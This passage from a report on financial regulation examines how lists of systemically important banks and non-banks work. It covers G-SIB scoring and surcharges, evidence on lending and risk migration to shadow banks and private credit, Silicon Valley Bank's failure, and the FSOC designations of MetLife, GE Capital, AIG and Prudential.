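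The design of the score makes this worse. The score is relative, so a change in one bank's balance sheet alters other banks' scores (ECB 2023). If a competitor shrinks in December, a bank that does nothing gets a higher score. The wide buckets strengthen the incentive, according to a policy brief from SUERF, a European finance forum, because crossing a boundary changes a bank's requirement by at least half a percent of its risk-weighted assets.

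Averaging banks' figures over the year would remove most of the benefit of a December dip. Allen and Saunders showed in 1992 that greater use of quarterly averages in American capital rules had eliminated much of the earlier window dressing. Garcia and colleagues recommend averages for the global list, along with more use of supervisors' judgement. But the method in force at the end of August 2026 was still the January 2021 version. The Basel Committee used figures from the end of the 2024 financial year for its 2025 assessment.

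American rules differ in that the Federal Reserve scores each large bank in two ways and applies the higher surcharge. The first method copies the Basel score. A bank with at least 130 points under this method was still subject to designation in February 2026, according to the rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The second method replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets and multiplies a bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with a global total. It usually produces the higher surcharge.

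With fixed coefficients, a bank's surcharge can rise simply because the economy has grown. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest American banks, calculates that the average American surcharge has risen by 0.4 percentage points since 2016, or roughly $50 billion of capital. It attributes the whole increase to growth in bank reserves and government bonds. The group has an interest in lower surcharges, but the mechanism it describes is real. The Basel method has the opposite defect. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives book, no bank's score would change.

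### The 2021 evaluation and its critics

In 2019 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up a working group, chaired by Claudia Buch, then vice-president of Germany's central bank, to find out whether the reforms for banks thought too big to fail had worked. The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) covers extra loss-absorbing capital and debt, closer supervision, and resolution, which means the legal powers and plans for winding up a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. It includes banks on the global list and on the national lists of domestically important banks, which grew from 11 banks in 2013 to 132 in 2018.

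The group drew on a questionnaire to governments, interviews with investors, two public consultations, earlier research and its own statistical work on market prices and balance sheets. Six academics advised it on method. Because the group had no direct measure of systemic risk, it examined the steps by which the reforms were meant to work. Designated banks were expected to hold more capital and take fewer risks. Investors were expected to charge them more for borrowing, and to charge riskier banks more still. These changes were then expected to be large enough to affect the whole system.

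The clearest result is that banks became more resilient. Capital ratios rose after the crisis, and rose more at systemically important banks than at others. The estimated risk of default fell. Designated banks also became less profitable relative to others, as one would expect if they had lost a subsidy and taken fewer risks. Their balance sheets otherwise changed little compared with those of other banks, and the average bank on the global list still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions.

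It is harder to establish how much of this the list caused. Listed banks started with low ratios, so they had more ground to make up. Over the same years, the Basel III rules raised requirements for all banks, and central banks kept interest rates very low. Neither the years before 2007 nor 2008 itself is a fair baseline, because investors underrated risk in the first period and conditions were unusually bad in the second. The group acknowledges all of this and presents several of its findings as associations. One of its main findings is that market-based measures of systemic risk fell. But it also reports that these measures were broadly stable from 2000 to 2019 apart from the crisis, so the fall was a return to normal after 2008 rather than an improvement on the years before it.

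Total credit grew at about the same rate as the economy after the reforms, and other lenders made up the difference where listed banks lent less. Systemically important banks lost domestic market share on average, although the trend varied by country. These results go against the common fears that the reforms would restrict credit and that listing would entrench these banks. Most banking sectors still consist of a few very large banks and many small ones, however, and part of the lost business went to nonbank lenders, whose risks the group did not examine.

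The FSB had designed many of the reforms it was judging, so outside criticism is especially useful. The German economist Martin Hellwig commented on its June 2020 draft. In the published version, *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), he praises the draft as more comprehensive and competent than any other survey he knows of, but sums up the state of the financial system as "safer, yes, but not safe". He thinks "safer" is too weak a standard, and he is less optimistic than the FSB about how much remains to be done.

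He objects that the draft treated capital mainly as protection against insolvency and a way to discourage gambling. Capital also determines how a solvent bank reacts to a loss. If a bank with equity worth 2 percent of its assets loses 1 percent of its assets, half its equity is gone, and it must shed about half its assets to restore the ratio unless it raises more equity. A bank that started with 20 percent equity has to shed only about 5 percent. The weaker bank's forced sales push down prices and cut off borrowers even if it never fails, so a study of default probability misses some of what capital does.

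Hellwig adds that a heavily indebted bank will resist raising equity even when doing so would benefit society, because part of the gain goes to its existing creditors. The final report describes this bias, which implies that designated banks would not have reached the same capital ratios voluntarily.

He also objects to treating systemic risk as a chain of cause and effect from one bank's decisions to the system. Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy caused losses at a large American money market fund. Investors then pulled out of such funds, the funds stopped lending, and Aareal Bank, a German property lender whose solvency was never in doubt, lost access to funding. Aareal did not need a direct link to Lehman to be harmed, because it relied on the same kind of funding. The global score counts a bank's claims on other financial firms and its debts to them, but does not directly measure this shared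 exposure.

Hellwig disagrees most sharply with the evaluation about resolution. The evaluation describes great progress in laws and plans, but also remaining obstacles. Hellwig considers these so serious that the orderly winding-up of a large cross-border bank remains a "pipedream". Separate national authorities take charge of its subsidiaries, politicians are reluctant to impose losses on creditors, and the EU lacks both enough funding for banks in resolution and a government backstop. There were few cases on which to judge this. By 2021 authorities had put three systemically important banks through resolution, while governments continued to support small and medium-sized ones. At least one later case supports his pessimism. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a sale of Credit Suisse, a bank on the global list, instead of using its resolution plan.

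### Less lending or safer lending

A designated bank can reduce its risk by lending less or by lending the same amount to safer borrowers. If it lends less, borrowers must find another lender or do without. If it shifts to safer borrowers, only risky borrowers have to look elsewhere, and the change does not show up in the bank's total lending. Studies of individual loans can distinguish the two responses.

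Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in lending at listed banks with the change at unlisted banks over the same period. If lending grows by 2 percent at listed banks and by 6 percent at similar unlisted banks, the estimated effect of listing is a reduction of 4 percentage points in lending growth. This estimate is valid only if lending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the listing.

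Behn and Schramm (2020) applied the method to syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share. They found that the reforms had no effect on the total supply of credit from listed banks, but that both the borrowers and the loans became substantially less risky. The gap between the interest rates charged by listed banks and other banks also narrowed. Behn and Schramm take this as indirect evidence that listed banks were losing their cheap funding, since a bank that borrows cheaply can lend cheaply. The rates at which the banks themselves borrow are stronger evidence.

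Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, in *GSIB status and corporate lending*, also studied syndicated loans, but only in the year around the first official list in November 2011. According to a VoxEU column on the research, their sample consists of 81 international banking groups that regulators had at some point considered for listing. This makes the comparison fairer than one between giant banks and ordinary ones. They also used a leaked list published by the Financial Times, which was only partly accurate, so what banks expected differed from what the official list later confirmed.

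By one estimate, designation reduced the supply of syndicated loans to risky companies by 8 percent. Those companies then grew more slowly in assets, investment and sales than similar companies that borrowed from undesignated banks. The effect seems to come from stricter supervision rather than the capital surcharges. The timing fits this, since the surcharges did not apply until 2016, although banks could have started preparing for them earlier.

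The most detailed evidence on the surcharge itself comes from the United States. In *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending*, Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2019) used confidential Federal Reserve data on corporate loans of more than $1 million, which cover about three-quarters of all such lending in the country. They compared eight listed banks with 24 others from 2014 to 2017. The surcharge was phased in by equal annual steps from 2016, so it changed over time for reasons unrelated to what any bank was doing. Because many companies borrow from several banks, they could compare how much a listed and an unlisted bank lent to the same company in the same year. If the company wanted less credit, that would affect lending from both banks.

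A surcharge one percentage point higher reduced a bank's loan commitments by about 4 percent relative to other banks lending to the same company. When Favara and colleagues instead followed each pair of bank and borrower over time, they estimated a reduction of 2 to 3 percent. Even the smaller estimate is substantial, because commitments changed by an average of only 0.2 percent a year in that period. The higher surcharge also raised the chance that a bank ended or did not renew an existing loan by at least 3 percentage points, from a base of about 30 percent.

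The remaining loans also looked safer. Listed banks asked for more collateral and guarantees, and the share of borrowers they rated below investment grade fell by 2 percentage points for each point of surcharge. But these banks use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they need, which gives them a reason to rate borrowers generously when capital becomes more expensive. Favara and colleagues accept that the banks may have lowered their estimates of risk, reduced the risk itself, or both. The tighter collateral terms are better evidence of safer lending because they don't depend on the banks' estimates.

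Companies that depended on listed banks did not borrow less in total, because they switched to banks with lower surcharges or none, and their investment did not fall. Favara and colleagues warn that the four years they studied were a time of economic expansion and plentiful credit, and that switching may be much harder in a recession. That could help explain why Degryse and colleagues did find damage. The year they studied included the European debt crisis, and they looked at risky borrowers, who have fewer alternatives.

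The American estimate gives a rough value for m, the share of activity that moves. If the effect is proportional to the surcharge, a 2.5 percent surcharge would reduce a listed bank's corporate lending by about 10 percent. In the earlier illustration, listing lowered total risk as long as less than 17 percent of activity moved, even if that activity became three times as risky. In the American case, the lending moved to other large banks under similar rules, so its risk probably rose much less than that.

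The true share may be smaller still. When a borrower leaves a listed bank for an unlisted one, lending falls in the treated group and rises in the comparison group, so the method counts the move twice. If two groups each lend $100 billion, and $2 billion moves from one to the other, the measured gap is 4 percent, although only 2 percent has moved. Favara and colleagues' chart shows lending by unlisted banks rising after 2016 while lending by listed banks fell, so some double counting is likely. The finding that lending moved still holds, but 4 percent looks like an upper estimate.

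### Whether investors still expect a rescue

Listing was meant to weaken the implicit guarantee, but it may have strengthened it. In a technical paper for Germany's central bank, Bednarek and Roling (2021) reason that listed banks' funding costs should have risen if the reforms worked.

The FSB's working group found that the funding advantage of systemically important banks had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the 2007–08 crisis. It tended to be smaller in countries that had gone further with resolution reforms, and it grew again during the pandemic. Other signs were more favourable. The price of insurance against a large bank's default had become more sensitive to the bank's risk. Rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming government support for unsecured creditors, though they did not rule it out. Investors treated debt issued by a bank's parent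 company, which is meant to absorb losses first, as riskier than its subsidiaries' debt.

The Financial Services Forum told the FSB that markets no longer regard the American banks on the list as too big to fail. Other estimates show a small remaining advantage in funding costs. *Understanding the funding cost differences between global systemically important banks* estimates it at 9 basis points (0.09 percentage points) across all funding sources over a full credit cycle, and at about 18 basis points counting only interest-bearing sources. On $1 trillion of interest-bearing funding, 18 basis points equals $1.8 billion a year.

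That sum helps estimate whether a bank gains financially from being listed. Assume that a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a surcharge of 2 percent, and that equity costs it eight percentage points a year more than debt. The extra $20 billion of equity then costs $1.6 billion a year, which roughly cancels out the advantage. The eight-point gap is probably too high, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a bank with less debt. But the advantage may have little to do with the list. Large banks borrowed cheaply before any list existed, and large companies in other industries may also borrow cheaply without any prospect of a rescue.

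Share prices offer a more direct test of the effect of being named. In 1984 investors had bid up shares in the banks that they thought the American government would protect. In an event study of the international rules, Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) found that announcements of the new regulation reduced the value of the affected banks, while official designation as globally systemically important raised it, offsetting part of the loss. This suggests that shareholders disliked the duties and saw some value in the status. But investors may also have learned other things on the same days, such as that the surcharge was lower than they had feared.

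### Too few banks and too few failures

All these studies compare about 30 listed banks, and often far fewer, with several dozen unlisted ones. Banks are listed because they are the largest and most connected, so no unlisted bank closely resembles JPMorgan Chase. Statistical controls can adjust for differences in size or profitability, but only by assuming that the relationship observed among smaller banks also holds for the largest.

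A common remedy is to compare firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. This is difficult here because few banks score close to 130 points, and some can use window dressing to choose their side of the threshold. Window dressing also affects the American study, which assumes that banks cannot precisely control their surcharges. The assumption is sound for the first surcharge, which took effect in 2016 but was based on data from December 2014, eight months before the Federal Reserve published the rule. It is weaker for later years. Research cited by Garcia and colleagues shows that listed American banks cut their derivatives at year-end, and the cuts grew after the list began.

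Favara and colleagues have detailed records of many loans, but this does not solve the problem either, because only eight banks were subject to the surcharge. If one of the eight changed its strategy for unrelated reasons, all its loans would change together. The study's margins of error account for correlation within each bank-borrower pair but not for shocks to a whole bank, so its estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

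Bank failures would be the most direct evidence of safety, but they are too rare to be informative. If each of 30 listed banks had a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, one would expect three failures over ten years, or 1.5 if listing halved the risk. The chance of at most one failure in that decade would be about 56 percent if listing halved the risk and about 20 percent if it had no effect. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. In practice they cluster, so a decade with few failures is even weaker evidence that listing works.

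## Statistical studies of risk outside the bank lists

When listed American banks cut their corporate lending after 2016, the borrowers mostly switched to other banks, which supervisors also inspect. Some lending moves outside the banking system to non-banks (or shadow banks), which lend without taking insured deposits. They include investment funds, insurers, mortgage companies and collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), vehicles that sell bonds to buy corporate loans.

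A bank can make a loan and then sell it to a fund, or a fund can lend directly to a company that the bank has turned down. The bank can also lend to the fund, which lends to the company. The loan to the company is then off the bank's books, but the bank still bears some of the risk.

Capital rules can make this last route attractive. Suppose a bank holds capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 million loan to an ordinary company counts in full, so it requires $10 million of capital. If a fund makes the loan instead, and the bank lends the fund $65 million against it, the bank's loan may count at only 20 percent of its value and require $1.3 million.

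### Selling loans to save capital

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) followed large corporate loans after banks had made them, using a confidential register in which American regulators record who owns each share of each loan. The data run from 1993 to 2014. Like Favara and colleagues' study of the surcharge, the paper compared banks that shared a borrower, here banks with more and less capital that held the same loan in the same year.

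A bank with one percentage point less capital was about 0.16 percentage points more likely to reduce its share of a loan in a given year. That is a small effect, since banks reduced 37 percent of their shares in an average year. The effect was about 0.5 points for loans that examiners had criticised, which usually require more capital. Non-banks filled much of the gap. When the banks behind a loan had 2.1 points less capital on average (one standard deviation), non-banks held 3.25 percentage points more of it, compared with an average of 23.1 percent. The estimate for non-banks compares different loans, so hidden differences between them could distort it.

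In 2012, the American proposal for applying the Basel III rules was unexpectedly harsher in places than the international text. For example, it sharply limited how much of the value of mortgage servicing rights banks could count as capital. Some banks were suddenly short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate loans, which allowed a better test of whether shortfalls cause banks to sell loans. Each extra point of shortfall raised the chance that a bank sold part of a loan in the next quarter by about 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 2.5 percent. Non-banks' holdings also grew more in loans whose banks had larger shortfalls.

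Capital rules therefore cause some migration, but they explain less of the long-term trend. Non-banks' share of these term loans, which borrowers receive in full at the start, rose from about 20 percent in 1993 to 70 percent in 2014. It rose fastest between 2002 and 2006, before regulators had listed any bank or tightened the rules after the crisis. Irani and colleagues studied capital requirements in general, so their results apply to the surcharge on listed banks only if banks respond to it as they do to other requirements.

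The same study gives some evidence on k, the riskiness of activity after it moves. In 2008, credit shrank more for loans that had relied more on non-banks, and the affected companies did not replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. A one-standard-deviation increase in the non-bank share accounted for 19.2 percent of the average fall in loan prices. The effects were worse where the loans' owners had fragile funding, as hedge funds and broker-dealers did. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that non-banks did harm overall, because non-banks may also have made credit cheaper in normal times.

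### How much regulation explains

In the American mortgage market, non-banks' share of new loans rose from roughly 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) compared counties by how exposed their banks were to new regulatory burdens. Banks retreated further in the more exposed counties, and non-banks partly replaced them. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that regulation accounted for about 60 percent of non-banks' growth and online lending technology for about 30 percent.

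That split is approximate, and an earlier draft by Buchak and colleagues put it at 55 and 35 percent. "Regulation" is a broad category that includes lawsuits and a change of supervisor as well as capital rules. The evidence for technology's role is that online lenders gained customers while charging 14 to 16 basis points more, presumably because borrowers valued the convenience. Non-banks sold most of their mortgages with guarantees from government-backed agencies, so much of the default risk ended up with the state even though the lending had left the banks.

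Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, is a more disputed case. Many of the borrowers are mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms. The survey *Private Credit Markets* (2026) cites a 2022 study that attributed two-thirds of non-bank lending to regulatory constraints on banks. The usual explanation is that funds can lend with less capital than banks.

In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2024) applied bank capital rules to 111 business development companies, a type of American fund that must publish its holdings. At the end of 2024 the median fund had capital worth 36 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 13 percent at large banks. In a simulated severe recession the average fund had 30.4 percent, and only one fell below the 4.5 percent minimum for banks. These funds did not grow by holding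 less capital than banks. They make up only about a fifth of private credit, but Chernenko and colleagues expect similar results for other funds, which hold similar loans and whose banks limit their borrowing.

A different capital rule does determine whether a bank prefers to lend to the company or to the fund. Chernenko and colleagues compare the two options for a bank that holds capital equal to 20 percent of risk-weighted assets. Their assumptions give the following yearly figures per $100 lent.

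| | Loan to a mid-sized company | Loan to a private credit fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees | $11.03 | $7.18 |
| Expected losses | $1.60 | $0.01 |
| Operating costs | $1.38 | $0.20 |
| Cost of borrowed money | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| Profit after 25% tax | $2.66 | $1.17 |
| Bank's own capital | $20 | $4 |
| Return on that capital | 13.3% | 29.3% |

The loan to the fund earns less than half as much as the loan to the company but needs only a fifth of the capital, because it counts at 20 percent of its value. If it counted in full, its return would be about 9 percent, and the bank would do better to lend to the company.

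Large banks also manage their own private credit funds, although doing so gives up the advantage of cheap bank funding. Chernenko and colleagues explain this as "supervisory arbitrage", meaning that banks move risky loans into funds to avoid the burden of defending them to examiners. In 2013 American supervisors issued guidance on how they expected banks to manage loans to heavily indebted companies. Two of the three agencies withdrew it in December 2025.

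Nobody has measured the cost of supervision directly, so it has to be inferred from what banks do. If funds pay only half a percentage point more than banks to borrow, a tiny saving in operating costs would justify moving loans to them. If they pay 1.55 points more, banks' costs would have to be at least 63 percent higher than the funds'. This complicates the case for designation, because close supervision seems to have made listed banks lend more carefully but may also send risky loans elsewhere.

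### Staying below the line

A bank can also avoid stricter rules by staying small. The Dodd-Frank Act added requirements at $10 billion of assets and more at $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found unusually many banks just below each threshold. They found no such crowding before the law, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no rule changed.

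They used the crowding to estimate what the rules cost. Their model treats the rules as a tax on profits and finds the rate that would lead the observed number of banks to stay below the thresholds. The estimated rate is 0.41 percent of profits at $10 billion and a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion. A $50 billion bank would therefore pay about $4.2 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates are usually much larger. The method depends on assumptions about how many banks of each size there would be without the rules, but an alternative assumption gave similar results.

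In simulations, the law increased the market share of banks above $50 billion, although those banks faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks opened. This would entrench the largest banks, but other forces may have outweighed the effect, since the FSB's evaluation found that systemically important banks lost domestic market share on average.

In 2019, following the 2018 law, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with four categories. Regulators also consider other risks, such as foreign business, but size determines the category for most banks.

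| Category | Main criterion | Federal Reserve stress test | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | $100–250 billion | Every two years | Lighter liquidity rules |
| III | $250–700 billion | Every year | Tighter liquidity rules and an extra leverage limit |
| II | $700 billion or more | Every year | Must count paper losses on bonds available for sale |
| I | American G-SIBs | Every year | Capital surcharge and debt that can absorb losses |

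The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) tracked bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Clustering just below $50 billion eased after that threshold was removed, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. Banks began to cluster just below the new thresholds of $100 billion and, less strongly, $250 billion. The evidence at the new thresholds is limited because five banks passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and pandemic deposits and inflation were making all banks larger at the time.

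Like the American surcharge, these fixed thresholds become stricter as the economy grows. In June 2026, bank associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise the thresholds to reflect growth and inflation since 2019 and to index them in future (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). These changes would not settle whether the original thresholds were set at the right level, a question that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank raised in 2023.

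### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors in California. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit.

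The bank was in Category IV, the least strictly regulated of the four categories. Because it used little short-term wholesale funding, it did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Its first stress test by the Federal Reserve was due in 2024, three years after it entered the category. It could also exclude paper losses on bonds available for sale when calculating its capital.

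The Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, on 28 April 2023. The review found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become and had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review concluded that the 2019 rule and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards, added complexity and made supervisors less assertive.

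According to the review, the bank would have faced full liquidity requirements, earlier stress tests and stronger capital rules under the earlier rules. It would have fallen about 9 percent short of the liquidity requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. In the review's assessment, tougher rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the other board members had not reviewed the report before publication.

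Even the strictest category had gaps that mattered here. The bank's largest paper loss, about $15 billion, was on bonds classified as held to maturity, and no American bank has to deduct such losses from capital. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed very low short-term interest rates, so it would not have tested the bank against the rising rates that sank it. Earlier liquidity reporting might have alerted supervisors sooner, but they had already left many warnings unenforced. The case is good evidence that the 2019 rule removed useful safeguards, but weaker evidence that they would have saved the bank.

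The 2023 bank failures also show that a bank can be systemic without being on the global list. On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC protected uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank about half its size, using a procedure that Congress had created in 1991. The FDIC later estimated the cost at about $16 billion and charged it mostly to large banks. On 1 May First Republic, a third large regional bank that was not on the list, failed. JPMorgan Chase, which already had the highest surcharge, grew larger by buying most of it.

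### Many small banks failing together

*Too Many to Fail*, a 2020 article by the law professors Jeremy Kress and Matthew Turk, argues that concern about giant banks has distracted policymakers from the more common pattern in banking crises, in which many small banks fail at about the same time. It criticises the 2018 law, which also loosened the rules for community banks on the grounds that they pose no systemic risk.

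American history supports the pattern in these studies, with many banks failing around the same time. Between 1980 and 1994, more than 1,600 insured banks failed or needed help, and about 500 failed in the years after 2008. Similar banks tend to make similar loans, often in the same region, so one shock can hit them all.

An example shows why a list can miss this. In a system of 100 banks, each has $2 billion of assets and a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all hold the same assets, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once, which would involve as many assets as the failure of one $200 billion bank. A size threshold set to catch a bank that large would miss all 100.

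Small banks may have a reason to take similar risks. In a 2007 model by the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, regulators can sell failed banks to healthy ones when only a few fail, but they rescue some when many fail because there are too few healthy buyers. Each bank therefore gains by taking the same risks as the others. The incentive is stronger for small banks, which could not expect a rescue if they failed alone.

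It is less clear that many bank failures would cause a systemic crisis. The FDIC handled most of the small failures after 2008 by selling the banks to others, and their depositors did not panic. The failures of 2023 do show the danger of shared exposures, since American banks together had about $620 billion of paper losses on securities at the end of 2022. But most of the banks that failed that spring were far larger than the community banks Kress and Turk discuss. Their argument supports keeping basic rules for all banks more than it supports adding banks to the list.

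### Lending to the lenders

Private credit was worth about $1.7 trillion in 2023, and FinRegRag's *Evolving Private Credit* cites estimates of $2.0 to $2.5 trillion from the BIS and the FSB, which use broader definitions. The shift away from banks has been slower across American business lending as a whole. Banks directly provided 47.1 percent of this lending in 2024, down from 56.7 percent in 1980, while non-banks' share rose from 28.8 to 37.4 percent, according to the Cleveland Fed's *How Exposed Are Banks to Business Loans Made by Nonbank Lenders* (2026).

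Banks finance part of what non-banks lend. In Chernenko and colleagues' data, the median fund had debt equal to 48 percent of its assets, and bank credit lines made up about two-thirds of the average fund's debt, so banks supply roughly a third of a typical fund's money. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much Nonbank Business Lending Is Indirectly Funded by Banks* (2026) conservatively estimates banks' extra exposure through non-banks at a steady 5 to 6 percent of business loans. The estimate covers only loans to businesses, but banks also fund mortgage companies and other lenders.

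*Bank Lending, NBFIs, and the Changing Architecture of Credit* (Callahan, 2025) cites the Federal Reserve's November 2025 report on financial stability, which put banks' commitments to non-bank financial firms at $2.5 trillion in the first half of that year. The Boston Fed (2026) found that these commitments had reached $2.7 trillion by early 2026 and that listed American banks accounted for most of this lending. The new figure was 64 percent higher than earlier disclosures, which had covered only money already lent. This implies that non-banks could still draw about $1 trillion.

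According to PYMNTS's *FDIC Finds Steep Rise in Loans From Banks to Nonbanks* (2026), the FDIC's 2026 risk review found that bank loans to non-banks grew at a compound rate of 22.7 percent, more than triple the rate of the next fastest-growing category. Part of the recent increase came from banks reclassifying existing loans after regulators changed the reporting forms. The FDIC warned that non-banks might have to sell assets in a downturn, which would lower the value of banks' collateral.

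So far the loans look safe. The Boston Fed found that about 0.1 percent of them were in default in early 2026, compared with 1.4 percent of banks' ordinary business loans. A fund's investors also take the first losses. They typically supply about half its assets, and the average fund in the simulated recession lost 16.6 percent of its assets before counting its income. But a low default rate in good times is weak evidence of how the loans would perform in a crisis, and the simulation took its loss rates from tests of bank loans. Even if no fund defaults, many could draw on their credit lines at once, and the listed banks would have to supply the cash when it was hardest to raise.

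In the break-even formula, such loans would count as activity that has moved, although listed banks still carry some of the risk. That remaining exposure makes the move less dangerous if the banks' claims are as well protected as they appear, but more dangerous if funds and banks come under strain together. In March 2026, American regulators were preparing capital rules meant to encourage banks to lend more. PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the rules could also help private credit. By the arithmetic of Chernenko and colleagues, that could happen if the rules reduced the cost of lending to funds by more than they reduced the cost of lending to companies.

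## Court cases and firms that left the lists

Many of the lenders that took over business from American banks have no federal supervisor for the whole firm. Congress foresaw this problem in 2010, when it let the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) list individual non-banks. The Council has listed four firms, and none is still on the list. In Europe, firms have gone to court to leave two lists of large technology companies. What firms will spend or sell to get off a list helps show whether being listed is a burden or something lenders and customers reward.

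### How the Council lists a non-bank

A company is eligible if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. Two-thirds of the Council's voting members must agree to designate it, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the Council. They can do so if serious distress at the company, or its size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten American financial stability. Congress gave them ten factors to weigh, including how much the company borrows and how much it depends on short-term funding. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets standards for its capital, liquidity, risk management and plans for an orderly failure.

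In its 2012 guidance, the Council divided its reviews into three stages. Staff screened non-banks against numerical thresholds, then studied a smaller group using mostly public and regulatory information. Companies did not learn that they were under review until the third stage, when they could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. A listed company can sue, but the judge may decide only whether the listing was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that normally favours the agency.

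AIG and GE Capital accepted their listings. Prudential asked for a hearing and lost by seven votes to two. MetLife sued.

| Firm | Listed | Left | How it left | Total assets on leaving, compared with listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote | Less than half |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, 6–3 | About a tenth smaller |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, unanimous | About a sixth larger |
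| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling | Little changed |

### MetLife's case

The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the following year, its staff met the insurer's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council then voted 9–1 to list it. The dissenter was the member the president appoints for insurance expertise.

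Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled MetLife's listing on 30 March 2016. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), she rejected the insurer's argument that its foreign business, more than 30 percent of its assets, made it ineligible, but she found for the company on two main grounds.

The Council departed from its own guidance when it designated MetLife, but did not admit it. The 2012 guidance sorted six criteria into two groups. Size, connections and substitutability would show how much damage a firm's distress could do, while borrowing, short-term funding and existing regulation would show how vulnerable the firm was to distress. For MetLife, the Council used all six to assess damage and never considered how likely distress was. Agencies may change their policies if they explain why, but the Council's lawyers insisted that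 nothing had changed.

The Council had also promised to list a firm only if its distress could disrupt finance severely enough to significantly damage the wider economy. For MetLife, it mostly added up what others stood to lose. It noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife contracts, but did not estimate their losses or identify which institutions would get into trouble as a result. It refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, reasoning that creditors who sold the collateral would push down market prices. Collyer pointed out that it had not quantified that effect either.

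Her other main ground was that the Council had not weighed the costs of the listing, without which a regulator cannot know whether a listing does more harm than good. MetLife said the listing would cost it billions of dollars and so weaken the company it was meant to strengthen. The Council replied that the law did not require it to weigh costs. According to the law firm Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the Council also argued that a company's costs have no bearing on whether its distress would threaten the financial system. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted unreasonably by ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants.

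Professors who supported the Council had argued in the *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) that Congress wanted judges to defer to it and that the listing easily passed the test. Collyer's finding on the guidance is narrower, since the Council could have addressed it by explaining itself or rewriting the guidance. Her finding on cost would affect every listing based on judgement. No higher court has settled whether she was right. The government appealed, but under President Trump it agreed with MetLife to drop the case, which ended in January 2018.

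The judgment therefore leaves open whether MetLife was dangerous, but it is better evidence that the listing was a burden. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day of the ruling, whereas the event study of global banks found that designation had raised their value. The banks were already closely supervised and could hope for cheaper funding, while MetLife was getting a new supervisor whose capital rules did not yet exist. Two months before the ruling, MetLife had announced a plan to separate much of its American retail business, partly to escape the extra regulation.

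### Three exits by vote

General Electric went further, announcing in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital and then ask the Council to remove the listing. GE Capital sold property loans and buildings to Wells Fargo and the investment firm Blackstone, and sold Antares, which lends to companies owned by private equity firms, to a Canadian pension fund. It cut its commercial paper, short-term debt that a borrower must keep renewing, from about $43 billion to about $5 billion. The Council concluded that the company had fundamentally changed and no longer posed the same threat.

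The listing was only one of General Electric's reasons for shrinking GE Capital. Its managers wanted to concentrate on industry, and investors had disliked GE Capital since 2008, when it needed government guarantees to borrow. General Electric's shares rose by about 11 percent on the day of the announcement, but that gain reflects the whole change of strategy. GE Capital is still the strongest example of a company reducing the features that got it listed, because its supervisors and its owners wanted the same thing.

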